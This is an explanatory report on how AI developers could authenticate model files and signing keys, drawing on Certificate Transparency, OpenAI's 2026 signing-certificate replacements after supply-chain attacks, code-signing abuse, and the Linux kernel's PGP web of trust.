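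A log may take up to a day to add a certificate to its tree, and website owners don't want to wait that long. So the authority first sends logs a draft of the certificate. Each log's operator answers with a *signed timestamp*, a promise to include the certificate within the time limit. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate. Chrome, Firefox and Safari reject a certificate unless it has timestamps from at least two different logs, according to Treitz and Künnemann.

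Programs called *monitors* download everything in the logs, check that nothing has disappeared and alert owners to new certificates for their domains. A monitor can't tell on its own whether a new certificate for larkfield.example is false, so Larkfield has to know which certificates it ordered.

If browsers had required timestamps from public certificate logs in 2011, they would have rejected the false Google certificate that an intruder issued through DigiNotar unless it carried them. Getting those timestamps would have put the certificate in a public log, where Google could have found it within about a day.

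### If the log's operator is dishonest

A third option for the intruder might have been to get help from a log operator. A dishonest operator can sign a timestamp for a certificate but never add the certificate to the log. It can also hide the certificate from monitors by showing them a different version of the log from the one it shows others.

In September 2026, Treitz and Künnemann published a formal analysis of how far the system withstands this. They modeled it in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol and can prove that none exist, assuming the cryptography is sound. They tested for accountability, meaning that if a browser accepts a false certificate, the evidence should identify everyone responsible and nobody innocent.

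| System | Who has to be honest for accountability to hold |
|---|---|
| Certificate authorities alone | An outside checker who confirms certificates with the owners |
| Plain Certificate Transparency | The monitor and the log |
| With auditing of timestamps | The monitor |
| With gossip | The monitor and the log |

Plain Certificate Transparency therefore moves much of the trust from the authorities to the logs. An attacker needs more accomplices than before, because a certificate must have timestamps from two logs, but the attacker can choose which two. Browsers accept logs from only seven or eight operators, and the attack can succeed if any two of them are willing to cheat.

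*Auditing* removes the need to trust the log operators. Chrome users can opt in to sending Google a random sample of the certificates and timestamps their browsers receive. Google then checks the logs for the corresponding entries. If an entry is missing after the time limit, the signed timestamp proves that the operator failed to add the certificate as promised, and the certificate shows which authority issued it.

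With *gossip*, browsers would pass on the signed root hashes they receive, so that a monitor could compare them with its own and detect a forked view. But a root hash doesn't contain the certificate, so the monitor would learn that the log operator had cheated, but not whether a certificate authority had too. No browser adopted gossip, partly because browsers have no standard way to contact one another.

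Auditing covers only the certificates that browsers send in. If browsers audit each certificate with probability p, an attacker who uses false certificates on n participating users is caught with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If they audit one certificate in a thousand, the chance of detection is above 99.99% for an attack on 10,000 of these users but only 0.1% for an attack on a single user.

A browser could also ask for an inclusion proof itself. Treitz and Künnemann found that Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Brave don't do this, and they had no information about Microsoft Edge. One reason is privacy, because asking a log about a site's certificate tells the log's operator which site the user is visiting. Even if browsers did ask, an operator with a forked log could still fool them by showing each browser a tree that contained the certificate.

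### What this offers AI developers

A certificate for an AI developer's domain costs almost nothing. Hardeman put the retail price of domain-validated certificates at about $0.00 in 2018. A certificate for a well-known domain such as openai.com is also good evidence of the developer's identity, because many people know the domain and a change of owner would be news.

A web certificate authenticates a server rather than a file. Software makers sign files with a related kind, the code-signing certificate. But a developer can publish the public key for its models on its website, and the web certificate then protects the key on its way to the verifier. The verifier can then use the key to check copies of the model from anywhere, including Hugging Face. This is only as safe as the website, because somebody who breaks into the site can replace the key, and the web certificate will protect the new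 key in the same way.

The certificate still names only a domain, so the verifier has to learn from another source that OpenAI's domain is openai.com and not open.ai. A regulator that deals with a few dozen developers could confirm each one's domain once, for example during registration, and keep a list, much as Stripe does for its customers.

The regulator could also remove most of the DigiNotar risk by accepting certificates for each developer on its list from only two named authorities. In the example with 200 authorities, this would cut the yearly chance of a dangerous break-in from 18% to 0.2%. The verifier's software has to enforce this limit. A DNS record can also restrict which authorities may certify a domain, and Mozilla keeps a list of the identifiers to use in it. The record is a sensible precaution, but the authority itself checks it, so an intruder who controls the authority's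 servers can skip the check.

This leaves the developer more dependent on those two authorities. If one of them proved as unreliable as Symantec, the regulator would want to drop it quickly, but could do so only if the developer already had a certificate from the other. The limit also doesn't protect against somebody who hijacks the developer's domain, because even an honest authority would then certify the hijacker.

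Developers can already watch the certificate logs for their own domains, which takes little work because there are so few names to check. If they also logged their models, they could avoid some of the compromises browser makers have accepted. A 544-byte inclusion proof is tiny next to a model of many gigabytes, so the developer could ship the proof with the files. Nobody would then have to reveal an interest in a particular model by asking the log about it.

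Random auditing would help less, because an attacker with a false checkpoint or audit report might need to fool only one regulator, and sampling almost always fails when there is only one target. Regulators could compensate by comparing what they had received, since they are few and, unlike browsers, can contact one another directly. They could exchange complete certificates and timestamps as well as root hashes, which would give them evidence, missing from gossip, of who issued a false certificate.

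## OpenAI's application-signing certificates, replaced twice in 2026

A certificate that ties the right company to the right public key is still useless if someone else has a copy of the matching private key. OpenAI had to plan for that possibility twice in the spring of 2026. The keys involved sign its applications, such as the ChatGPT desktop app and the coding tool Codex, but a key for signing models could be exposed in the same ways.

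### Two incidents in six weeks

OpenAI builds its Mac applications with an automated workflow that downloads open-source packages. One was Axios, a package with over 100 million weekly downloads that programs use to exchange data over the web. In late March, attackers took over the account of a lead Axios maintainer and published two malicious versions, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. The versions were online for only a few hours.

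On March 31, OpenAI's workflow downloaded one of them and ran it. The same workflow had access to the certificate for signing OpenAI's Mac applications. (OpenAI presumably means the signing key as well.) OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published on April 10, that the malicious code had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of when the code ran and when the workflow loaded the certificate. It treated the certificate as stolen anyway, released new versions of its applications under a new certificate, and planned to revoke the old one on May 8.

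OpenAI traced the problem to a configuration mistake. The workflow referred to a component by a tag, which the component's maintainers can move to different code, instead of by a fixed hash. It also accepted new package versions with no waiting period. Since the malicious versions were available for only hours, a wait of a day or two would probably have kept them out.

OpenAI disclosed the second incident on May 13, five days after that revocation date. An attack on another open-source library, TanStack, had infected two employees' devices, which the intruders used to reach internal code repositories that included signing certificates. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) lists signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android as affected. The intruders took "limited credential material" from the repositories, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether that included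 the signing keys. After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun introducing waiting periods for new packages, but these two devices didn't have them yet.

The Mac certificate exposed in May seems to have been the replacement from April. OpenAI's April statement lists ChatGPT version 1.2026.051 as the first with the new certificate, and its May statement lists 1.2026.118 as the last with the certificate being replaced. OpenAI planned to revoke that certificate on June 12. It found no malicious software signed in its name in either incident.

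### How a Mac checks an application

For Mac software that people download from outside Apple's own store, Apple is both the certificate authority and a second checkpoint:

1. OpenAI joins Apple's developer programme and gets a Developer ID certificate from Apple.
2. OpenAI signs the application with the matching key.
3. OpenAI sends the application to Apple for *notarisation*. Apple scans it for known malware and, if it finds none, issues a ticket for it. Apple keeps the ticket on its servers, and the developer usually attaches a copy to the application.
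4. When a user first opens the application, a part of macOS called Gatekeeper checks for the ticket, both in the download and on Apple's servers, and confirms that it matches the application's contents.

Apple explains that signing and notarisation are independent and that different parties can do them. Notarisation is an automated scan, and Apple stressed in a talk for developers that it is not a review of the application. In the year before the talk, 99% of submissions received an answer within 15 minutes. New malware could well get through such a scan, but a thief with a developer's key still needs Apple to notarise each new program.

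### Why OpenAI could wait a month

After the Axios incident, OpenAI arranged with Apple to stop notarising new software signed with the old certificate. A thief could still have signed a fake ChatGPT but could not have had it notarised, so macOS would have blocked it unless the user deliberately overrode the warning. OpenAI's existing applications were already notarised, but revoking the certificate at once might have blocked new downloads and first launches of them. OpenAI therefore gave users until May 8 to update, and promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse. It gave the same reason for waiting until June 12 after the second incident.

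In the days before Apple stopped notarising software under the certificate, a thief who had taken everything in the workflow in March could have submitted malware to Apple as OpenAI. OpenAI therefore checked all the software Apple had notarised under the certificate and recognised all of it. This check resembles watching a transparency log for entries under one's own name, although Apple's record isn't public. Windows has no comparable record of everything a key has signed, so OpenAI's finding of no misuse is less well supported for its Windows key than for its Mac key.

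Notarisation also has gaps. In July 2026, two researchers showed that malware already on a Mac could replace a downloaded application without a new prompt after the user had run it once (SC Media, *macOS Gatekeeper vulnerability allows app replacement*, 2026). An impostor may not need a signature at all. In August, TechRadar's *Some Mac users think they're installing OpenAI Codex* described fake Codex pages that got Mac users to paste commands into the Terminal.

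The month's notice did not reach everybody. Heise's *Alleged malware* reported that after the first revocation, some users with old copies of ChatGPT, Codex or OpenAI's Atlas browser got a warning that the application contained malware, and macOS moved it to the trash. The applications were genuine, but these users had to download them again.

### Which older signatures survive

Revocation is harder to handle for files than for websites, because people keep files long after their signing certificates expire. Developers don't want to re-sign every old program, so they attach a *trusted timestamp*. The developer sends the signed program's hash to an independent timestamp authority, which adds the current time and signs the result. Windows still accepts the program after the certificate expires, because the timestamp shows that the developer signed it while the certificate was valid.

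If a thief steals the key, the certificate authority must choose the date the revocation takes effect. Windows rejects files timestamped after that date but still accepts earlier ones. Suppose Larkfield gets a certificate on January 1 and signs a release on February 10. A thief copies its key on March 31 and signs malware on April 3. Larkfield signs another release on April 5 and discovers the theft on April 10. All three files have timestamps.

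| Revocation takes effect from | Release of February 10 | Malware of April 3 | Release of April 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 (issue) | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| March 31 (theft) | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| April 10 (discovery) | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The thief can't make the malware look like a February release, because the timestamp authority uses its own clock. The date of the theft is therefore the best choice, but Larkfield has to know it. OpenAI knew the day in the Axios case because it could see when the malicious version had run, but someone who copies a key may leave no such trace.

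Certificate authorities have often revoked certificates late or set the wrong effective date. In *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) tracked revocations of Windows code-signing certificates for about five months in 2017. Authorities took an average of 171 days to revoke a certificate after security companies first detected malware signed with it. The median was 38 days, as some very slow cases, up to 1,553 days, raised the average. For 62 certificates, the authority set the effective date too late, so the signatures on 402 malicious files remained valid after the revocation.

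Public certificate authorities must now revoke certificates within 24 hours once a key compromise is confirmed, according to the consultancy Encryption Consulting. The month OpenAI took would be slow by that standard, but OpenAI had not confirmed a theft, and few certificate authorities have a notary that can block new software in the meantime.

### Stolen keys and borrowed companies

Criminals want signatures because Windows and antivirus programs are less likely to flag signed files. *Certified Malware*, a 2017 study of signed Windows malware by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, identified 72 certificates whose keys thieves had probably taken from legitimate publishers, and 27 that authorities had issued to people posing as real companies. Eight publishers confirmed a theft, and five of them had not known about it. In 2001, the authority VeriSign issued two certificates for "Microsoft Corporation"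 to an impostor who claimed to work there.

By 2017, criminals were probably getting most certificates directly from authorities under false identities instead of stealing signing keys. Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Issued for Abuse*, extracted 1,163 certificates from recent malware. Where timestamps allowed a check, about 45% had signed malware within a month of issue, and thieves could hardly have kept finding keys so soon after certification. One online shop for fraudulently obtained certificates acquired a new one every two days on average and took in $16,150 over 104 days.

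The largest recent case is Fox Tempest, a group that sold signatures as a service from at least May 2025. Customers paid thousands of dollars to upload malware, such as a fake installer for Microsoft Teams, and get it back signed. The group used Microsoft's own signing service to create more than a thousand certificates, each valid for only 72 hours. Microsoft (2026) thinks the group very likely passed the identity checks with stolen US and Canadian identities. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) adds that the group had set up hundreds of fraudulent accounts and impersonated legitimate organisations.

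Microsoft seized the group's website in May 2026, but the method remained in use. In November, Rogue Authority, a malware-analysis blog written by the AI model Claude, described a remote-control program disguised as a photo and signed with another three-day Microsoft certificate (*A signed “photo” that installs Python* (2026)). The industry has cut the maximum lifetime of code-signing certificates from 39 months to 460 days, partly to limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. Short lifetimes do much less against somebody who can keep getting new certificates.

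Revocation has the same weakness. Rogue Authority's *A font with no letters* (2026) describes malware signed with a certificate in the name of "Myiesha Parish". After the authority revoked it, the same program reappeared with a certificate in the name of "Carman Tew". Stricter company checks don't necessarily help either. Rogue Authority's *Five layers deep* (2026) describes malware that spied on cryptocurrency wallets and was signed with an extended-validation certificate in the name of a Norwegian chiropractic practice.

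Windows malware can be signed under an obscure name because the checks mostly favor software with any valid signature. A regulator that accepts only the expected developer's key can ignore almost all of this trade, just as it could have ignored a signature from Open-OSS.

In April 2026, an attacker broke into the certificate authority DigiCert by sending its support staff a malicious file disguised as a customer's screenshot. The attacker then used the staff's access to find codes that let anyone collect certificates DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and tied 27 of them to the attacker, according to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file*. Outsiders had reported 11 of the 27 after finding them on malware.

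The attacker collected certificates meant for DigiCert's customers, so DigiCert's checks on those customers may have been flawless. If an AI developer had been waiting for a certificate, the attacker could have signed software as that developer, using a key the developer had never seen. Code-signing certificates, unlike web certificates, don't have to appear in public logs, so the developer might not have found out until somebody came across the malware.

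### Weights have no launch check

Now suppose the key that the thief copied on March 31 signs Larkfield's models. The thief publishes a tampered checkpoint with a valid signature on a site that hosts copies of popular models. Larkfield can't ask a notary to reject the thief's files, because there is usually no notary for model files. The programs that load weights don't normally check signatures, and a careful user who does check will probably do it once, after downloading. If Larkfield revokes the key on May 8, someone who downloaded and checked the checkpoint in April has already seen the signature pass and has no reason to check it again.

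A month's delay was reasonable for OpenAI's Mac applications but would be a mistake for weights. Larkfield should announce the revocation immediately, because nothing else would stop the thief.

Even then the news would spread slowly. Apple can change what Macs trust through software updates, but it still took weeks to withdraw compromised certificates from the authority eMudhra. hoakley's *Compromised eMudhra certificates, an update* (2026) reports that most Mac software stopped accepting them in late October 2026, that some command-line tools did so only on November 9, and that owners of Macs running macOS 10.14 or earlier have to remove them by hand. Attackers do exploit such gaps. The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) describes an attack that used signed startup files on machines that had never received the revocations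 for those files. Model files have no such update channel, and a copy on a university server may stay there for years.

Larkfield could replace its signatures more easily than OpenAI could. A Mac application contains its signature, so OpenAI had to replace the whole application, but a model's signature can be a small separate file that covers the manifest. Larkfield could compare its old manifests with its own archive, sign them with a new key and publish the new signatures, and nobody would have to download the weights again. It could then reject everything the old key had ever signed, without needing to know when the theft happened. This would be a lot of work for a company with thousands of releases, but a developer with a few dozen checkpoints could do it in a day. Until users fetched the new signatures, their software would reject genuine models.

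They would also have to get the new public key from a separate source, such as Larkfield's website or a certificate from an authority. A message signed with the old key wouldn't be enough, because the thief could have signed it.

Regulators have an easier job. If a regulator recorded the hash of Larkfield's system card when it arrived on February 10, that record serves as a timestamp, and the regulator can still trust its copy after a key theft on March 31, whatever happens to the key. For anything that arrived later, the regulator can phone Larkfield and compare hashes.

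### Keeping the key out of reach

Since June 2023, the CA/Browser Forum has required public certificate authorities to ensure that their customers generate, store and use code-signing keys in a hardware device, which signs what its owner sends it but doesn't release the key. Apple issues Mac certificates under its own rules, and developers can keep those keys as ordinary files. OpenAI mentions "certificate injection into the job", which suggests that its Mac key was a file that the workflow could read. Its Windows key is harder to explain because it should have been in a hardware device. The repositories may have contained passwords for a remote signing device instead of the key itself, but OpenAI hasn't explained.

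Hardware would not have made the Axios workflow safe, because malicious code inside the workflow might still have used the device to sign something, much as the intruder at DigiNotar did. *Certified Malware* describes another way around the device, in which malware on programmers' computers copied itself into their software before they signed it. Malware on 180 such computers could reach 93,016 others. Hardware does limit how long an intruder can sign. Once Larkfield has removed the intruder, nobody has a copy of the key to use later, and a reliable record of what the device signed would show which signatures to reject.

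Requiring several people to sign gives stronger protection. Suppose five Larkfield employees each have a key, and verifiers accept a release only if at least three have signed it. If each key has a 1 in 100 chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that three or more are stolen that year is about 1 in 100,000. Larkfield can also lose two keys and still publish.

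The thefts may not be independent, though. The TanStack attack infected two OpenAI employees' devices at once, and five colleagues who install the same packages could easily all get the same malware. Larkfield would do better to give the signers separate hardware devices and have them sign on computers they don't use for development.

The signers also need an independent way to check the hashes. Three people who approve whatever hash the release system displays add little security, because an intruder in that system can display the hash of a tampered model. Each signer could instead compute the hashes from a copy that came straight from the training cluster and compare them with the manifest, though they can't inspect the weights by eye or repeat the training. This might take hours for a very large model. A developer that releases a major model every few months could accept that delay, but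 an application team that ships updates every week probably couldn't.

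## The Linux kernel developers' web of trust

In a web of trust, people share the job of confirming who owns each key by signing one another's keys, without a certificate authority. Few projects still work this way. When the cryptographer Peter Gutmann asked in December 2025 whether any did, people named the Debian Linux distribution and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system (Funk, 2025).

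Linux kernel developers are in some ways a better model for AI developers than websites are. Several hundred of them keep their keys in one shared collection, many work for competing companies, and an attacker who impersonated one of them might get code into a huge number of machines.

### What an endorsement says

The kernel developers use PGP, a signing and encryption system from 1991, mostly through a free program called GnuPG. Suppose Mira endorses Tom's key:

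1. They meet. Tom shows Mira his passport and gives her his key's *fingerprint*, a 40-character hash of the public key.
2. Mira downloads the key from wherever she likes, computes its fingerprint and compares the two.
3. She signs a statement that contains Tom's public key, name and email address.
4. She sends the signed statement to Tom, who attaches it to his key.

When Mira signs Tom's key, she vouches only that it belongs to him, not that he writes good code or would look carefully at somebody else's passport. Anyone who wants to rely on Tom's own endorsements has to judge for themselves how careful he is.

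GnuPG lets a verifier, say Lena, record such judgments. She can rate each key holder as a fully trusted endorser, a marginally trusted one or neither, and the ratings stay on her computer. By default, GnuPG accepts a key if one fully trusted endorser or three marginally trusted ones have signed it, and if the chain from Lena's own key has at most five steps. Lena has to rate every endorser along the chain herself. For example, Lena might fully trust Mira, who has signed Tom's key, and Tom might have signed Omar's. Lena's GnuPG won't accept Omar's key on Tom's signature alone until she rates Tom as fully trusted too.

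The rule of three protects against impostors only to the extent that the three endorsers make their mistakes independently. Suppose each marginally trusted endorser would wrongly endorse an impostor 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three checked the same forged passport, and a forgery that fools one of them fools them all, the chance is still 10%. GnuPG counts three endorsers in both cases, because it has no information about what they checked.

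Long chains are also risky. If each link has a 10% chance of being wrong, a chain of five is sound only 59% of the time (0.9^5).

### After the break-in of 2011

In 2011, intruders broke into kernel.org, the site that distributes the kernel. On September 30 that year, H. Peter Anvin, a developer who helped run the site, told colleagues who wanted their access back that they would need keys signed by other developers (Anvin, *kernel.org status*, 2011). They first had to make sure their own computers were clean. Ted Ts'o, another developer, warned in an exchange with Anvin (2011) that at least one colleague had felt sure of his machines, then looked carefully and found rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. A developer who signed a key from such a machine would be right about who owned it, but an intruder might already have a copy.

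The passport checks caused an argument. In a thread that Kletnieks (2011) joined, Frank Eigler asked what threat they were meant to prevent. The question was fair, because a passport is poor evidence of what Linus Torvalds, who started the kernel and still leads it, needs to know. If he has merged somebody's code for ten years, he needs to know that the key belongs to the person who sent that code. Torvalds said at the time that "*real* trust comes from people, not from signatures", according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News*.

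Torvalds still works much like that. In April 2026, the developer Dan Williams sent him a signed request to merge code, partly to test whether Torvalds had the version of his key with his new email address. Torvalds didn't have it and hadn't noticed. Torvalds (2026) replied that he doesn't compare email addresses and just wants the signature to be valid and "from a key I know". This is pinning, and it means the web matters to him mainly when a key is new.

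### A keyring kept by hand

Developers used to get keys and their endorsements from public keyservers that copied entries from one another. By 2019 this system was failing. Anyone could attach a signature to anyone else's key, so attackers *poisoned* some keys by attaching so many worthless signatures that ordinary software struggled to load them. Many operators had also shut down their servers because the keyserver software could not comply with European privacy law. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who looks after kernel.org for the Linux Foundation, reviewed the alternatives in *Distributing kernel developer PGP keys via pgpkeys.git* (2019).

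The newer keyserver keys.openpgp.org is safe from poisoning because it removes people's endorsements of each other's keys, but this also removes the web of trust. Kernel.org was already serving developers' keys from its own website, and many people relied on that. Ryabitsev objected that this made kernel.org a certifying authority, and intruders had broken into it before. His *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* tells developers to assume that any part of the infrastructure could be compromised at any time.

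So in August 2019 he put the keys and their endorsements into a git repository that anyone can copy, and he has curated it by hand since. His software discards endorsements from keys outside the collection, so a stranger can't poison a key in it. For each developer, the repository has a diagram of the trust paths to Torvalds's key, at most five steps long. The diagrams omit some paths because the tool draws only the four shortest that don't overlap, according to Kleine-König, a kernel developer who has worked on it.

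To join the keyring, a newcomer needs a signature from at least one person already in it, according to kernel.org's *Kernel developer PGP keyring*. (LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* says two, but kernel.org sets the rule.) The newcomer emails the key to kernel.org, which keeps a public archive of these messages. Kernel.org advises users to give Torvalds's key full trust. A script can then update their copies of the keyring every night, but only if the latest change to the keyring's repository is signed with a key that the user or Torvalds has signed directly. By default, the script refreshes keys the user already has and ignores new ones.

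This gives Ryabitsev a lot of power over who gets in, but he can't invent an endorsement, because anyone can check Mira's signature against Mira's key. He could only leave one out, and the affected developer would probably complain. An intruder on kernel.org's servers would have even less power, because they wouldn't have a key that the script accepts.

PGP also offers a good solution to the problem OpenAI had with its Mac certificates. A developer's key is a bundle of keys. The *certify key* carries the endorsements and lets the developer endorse others, and the developer can sign everyday work with a separate subkey. Ryabitsev recommends keeping the certify key offline, with a printed copy somewhere like a bank vault. If a thief copies the subkey, the developer can revoke it and make another with the certify key without losing any endorsements.

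### How endorsements wear out

In *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1* (2025), Kleine-König reported how much of the web depended on SHA-1, an old hash function that cryptographers no longer consider safe. Of the 7,976 signatures on the keyring's 602 keys, 6,045 (76%) used SHA-1. Without those signatures, 485 keys lose their path to Torvalds, and the core, in which every key can reach every other, shrinks from 358 keys to 94.

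Nearly all the remaining paths run through a single key. Its owner would have become about as important to the web as a root authority is to a browser, though nobody chose them. The maintainers also removed all keys that had expired by the end of 2023, which made those keys' endorsements useless. Kleine-König's *Drop obsolete signatures by Andrew Grover* (2025) removed one batch of these endorsements.

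An attacker can make two different inputs with the same SHA-1 hash. Verbücheln (2026) explains how this could win endorsements for a false identity. The attacker prepares two identities that share a hash, perhaps one in their own name and one in Torvalds's, and asks people to sign the harmless one. The signatures are then equally valid for the other, so endorsers who checked the passport and fingerprint perfectly could still have vouched for a fake Torvalds.

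But the attacker has to prepare both identities beforehand. Nobody is known to be able to find a second identity that matches an existing endorsement's hash, and before 2017 nobody had published even a prepared pair of matching SHA-1 inputs. An honest endorsement from 2011 is therefore still decent evidence. Anvin's call for a web of trust that year carried a SHA-1 signature. Current software rejects SHA-1 signatures anyway, which is simpler than judging them one by one but removes most of the kernel's web of trust.

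Werner Koch, who wrote GnuPG, seems to regret this. He told a user who had lost his old endorsements that the loss showed the web of trust "does not really work" to its full extent in real life (Koch's reply in *Questions about web of trust, new keys* (2026)). Lost endorsements can only be replaced if people sign again, and Kleine-König invited developers to a key-signing session at a conference in Nice in May 2025.

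Other projects have had deadlines for replacing old keys. From February 1, 2026, after months of warnings, Debian's package tool was due to reject keys that depend on SHA-1 signatures, as Prokop describes in *apt, SHA-1 keys + 2026-02-01* (2026). Devuan, a fork of Debian, had the same problem with the key for its packages. In a 2025 message on its developers' list, somebody proposed signing four affected releases with a different key that users already had on their machines. If a project distributes a spare key years before it is needed, it doesn't have to persuade users later that a new key is genuine.

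Keys, like hashes, become easier to break over time. In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number and the largest of its kind that anyone had publicly factored, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude*. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of data-centre GPUs could now break 1024-bit keys. By the usual estimate for the fastest publicly known method, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much. Ryabitsev's guide tells developers to replace RSA keys shorter than 2048 bits, and that minimum looks sufficient for now.

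A broken key does more damage than a weak hash. Somebody who has factored Mira's certify key can endorse anyone in her name and put any date on the endorsement, so verifiers have to reject all her endorsements, old and new. In *[PATCH v1] gpg-interface* (2026), Kleine-König argued to the git developers in February 2026 that a signature should stay good if the key was valid at the time and expired later. That is reasonable for an honest signer, but the date in a PGP signature comes from the signer's own computer, so a thief with an expired key could also backdate signatures.

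A signature made with a strong key can still depend on SHA-1, because Git has traditionally named each commit by its SHA-1 hash and a signature on a commit covers those hashes. LWN's *Weekly Edition for February 12, 2026* reports that large organisations can now afford to produce SHA-1 collisions, and that SHA-1 must be phased out by 2030.

The kernel's keyring was still being maintained in the spring of 2026. The change history in *Kernel developers PGP keys*, from no later than May, shows Ryabitsev adding seven new keys by hand in about two weeks. Meanwhile, Kleine-König was removing SHA-1 signatures, including some that had been added by mistake, and Ryabitsev had reversed a change that kept SHA-1 signatures whenever he imported a key.

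### XZ and what endorsers can't know

Even if all the signatures were fresh and every endorser had been careful, the verifier would know who holds each key but might still badly misjudge the person.

XZ Utils is a compression program that most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent about two years doing useful work on it and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, Tan published versions with a hidden backdoor that could have let the attacker into many servers. An engineer noticed that logins had slowed slightly, investigated, and found the backdoor before most systems had installed it. LF Decentralized Trust, the part of the Linux Foundation that works on digital identity, thinks Tan was most likely a persona that a state invented.

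Tan was a maintainer of XZ and had signed the malicious releases with Tan's own key. An endorsement that tied the key to the maintainer known as Jia Tan would therefore have been correct.

Meeting in person might have helped a little, because an attacker known only by an email address may not want to show a passport at a conference. But a state can issue a real passport in an invented name and send someone to use it, and Tan would then have had endorsements to show the next project. Affinidi, a company building a replacement for the kernel's web of trust, also points out that a patient attacker only has to become someone the community trusts.

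### The proposed replacement

XZ was nevertheless the reason the Linux Foundation gave for wanting something better. In October 2024 its head, Jim Zemlin, asked for a way for developers to prove that they were real people with real relationships, without a central database of identities. The resulting design replaces public signatures on keys with private *relationship credentials*. According to LF Decentralized Trust, it works roughly like this:

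1. Two developers who know each other connect through an app. Each app creates an identifier for this one relationship, and the two apps exchange them.
2. Each app signs a credential that records the relationship and gives it to the other.
3. A community, such as the kernel project, issues a membership credential to each person who meets its conditions. For the credential to count as proof of personhood, the community may issue only one to each person.
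4. The developer can prove to others that they hold such a credential. A *zero-knowledge proof* does this without disclosing anything else, such as the developer's name.

The identifiers stay the same when the keys behind them change, so a developer could move to a stronger key without losing every relationship. That would have avoided much of the kernel developers' trouble with SHA-1. Developers would also gain some privacy about whom they have met, since the kernel's present graph is public.

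But Kleine-König needed the public graph to discover that nearly all the paths ran through one key. If relationships are private, outsiders have to trust the community to notice such weaknesses. The community also decides who gets a membership credential, which makes it something like a certificate authority with a members' list. Neither relationships nor proof of personhood would stop a real person who behaves well for two years and then misbehaves.

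Some kernel developers were unimpressed. When Leemhuis posted extracts from the plan, another developer asked whether this wasn't just PGP's web of trust, "a 30 year old thing". But Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, presented the project with Affinidi's chief executive in February 2026, according to LF Decentralized Trust's *LF Member Summit 2026* (2026). ASML (2026), a Harvard laboratory involved in the work, reports that a workshop for kernel maintainers covered it the same week.

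The project seems to be running late. In December 2025, Ryabitsev hoped to have a replacement within a couple of months and a way out of PGP by the middle of 2026, but in May he was still adding PGP keys. He has compared an established web of trust to Facebook, which people stay on because everyone else is there.

The next milestone was a set of meetings in Prague in October. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* by Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026), a talk scheduled for October 7, was to demonstrate that the system was ready for kernel.org to adopt, according to its abstract. The kernel's maintainers were due to look at their own test version the next day, and Reed and Montgomery (2026) planned another demonstration, with audience participation, for October 9. As of early December, there seems to be no published account of the maintainers' verdict, and kernel.org's instructions still ask newcomers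 for a PGP signature.

### A web for 30 organisations

Some of the kernel's difficulties come from its size. Its 602 keys make 180,901 possible pairs, and most of those pairs will never meet. A group of 30 organisations, such as 20 AI developers and 10 auditors, has only 435 pairs, and all of them could meet in one day. If 15 pairs met at a time for ten minutes each, the 29 rounds would take just under five hours.

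A web for these 30 could borrow the kernel's better habits and drop some of the others:

- Each organisation has an identity key, which it keeps offline. It uses this key to endorse other organisations and to authorise separate keys for signing models or reports.
- An endorsement names the company, the register it appears in and its number there. It also records what the endorser checked, and it expires after two years.
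- The group publishes all endorsements.
- A verifier accepts an identity key that has direct endorsements from at least five members. Chains don't count.

Because signatures expire after two years, developers have to sign again at every second annual meeting. They can then replace a hash function that has started to look weak, and 15-year-old signatures don't pile up. Without chains of trust, nobody has to rate anybody else's judgment at second hand, and no single key can become a bottleneck.

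The meeting could produce the same shared error as the forged passport. If Larkfield's representative brings a forged letter of authority and 29 people look at it, they have made only one check between them. The members should divide the work. One could phone Larkfield's head office on a number it already had, another could compare the fingerprint with the one on Larkfield's website, and others could look up its directors in the company register or ask a client. If five independent checks each fail 10% of the time, all five fail together once in 100,000 cases, compared with one in ten for the letter alone.

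If the 19 other developers all decline to endorse Larkfield, out of spite or on legal advice, it can still get the five endorsements it needs from the ten auditors. If the rule required more than ten endorsements, or required one from a developer, the rivals would have a veto. The auditors aren't wholly independent, though, since the same rivals may be their best customers. A regulator should not treat a missing endorsement as evidence of anything, because a company can refuse for many reasons unrelated to the key.

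Five colluding members could endorse a false key in Larkfield's name. If each of the other 29 members independently had a 2% chance of being willing to cheat, the chance of at least five cheats would be about 0.025%. If only three endorsers were needed, as in GnuPG, it would be about 2%. These figures are optimistic, because cheats recruit one another and companies with the same owner should count as one.

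Publishing the endorsements probably protects Larkfield better than the arithmetic does. Larkfield only has to watch the public list for a second key under its own name, and the signatures on that key would identify the colluders. Their best option would be to give the false endorsements privately to one regulator, so verifiers should refuse any endorsement that isn't on the public list. That requires everyone to see the same list.

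Kernel developers can admit newcomers on a single endorsement partly because the newcomers have often been submitting code for some time and the endorser knows their work. A new AI company may have no public record, and its competitors gain if it has to wait for an endorsement. An auditor might endorse it, but perhaps only as a paying client. The regulator could check newcomers itself and count its own endorsement as sufficient, but that would make it a small certificate authority, with the usual drawbacks. Other verifiers, particularly abroad, might not want to rely on it.

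PGP endorsements are tied to people, which suits the kernel. Dan Williams could change his email address and keep his key and his standing with Torvalds. But a company like Larkfield needs to keep its key when its head of security leaves for a competitor. Her passport proves her identity but not her authority to sign for Larkfield, and an endorsement in her name would go with her to the new job.

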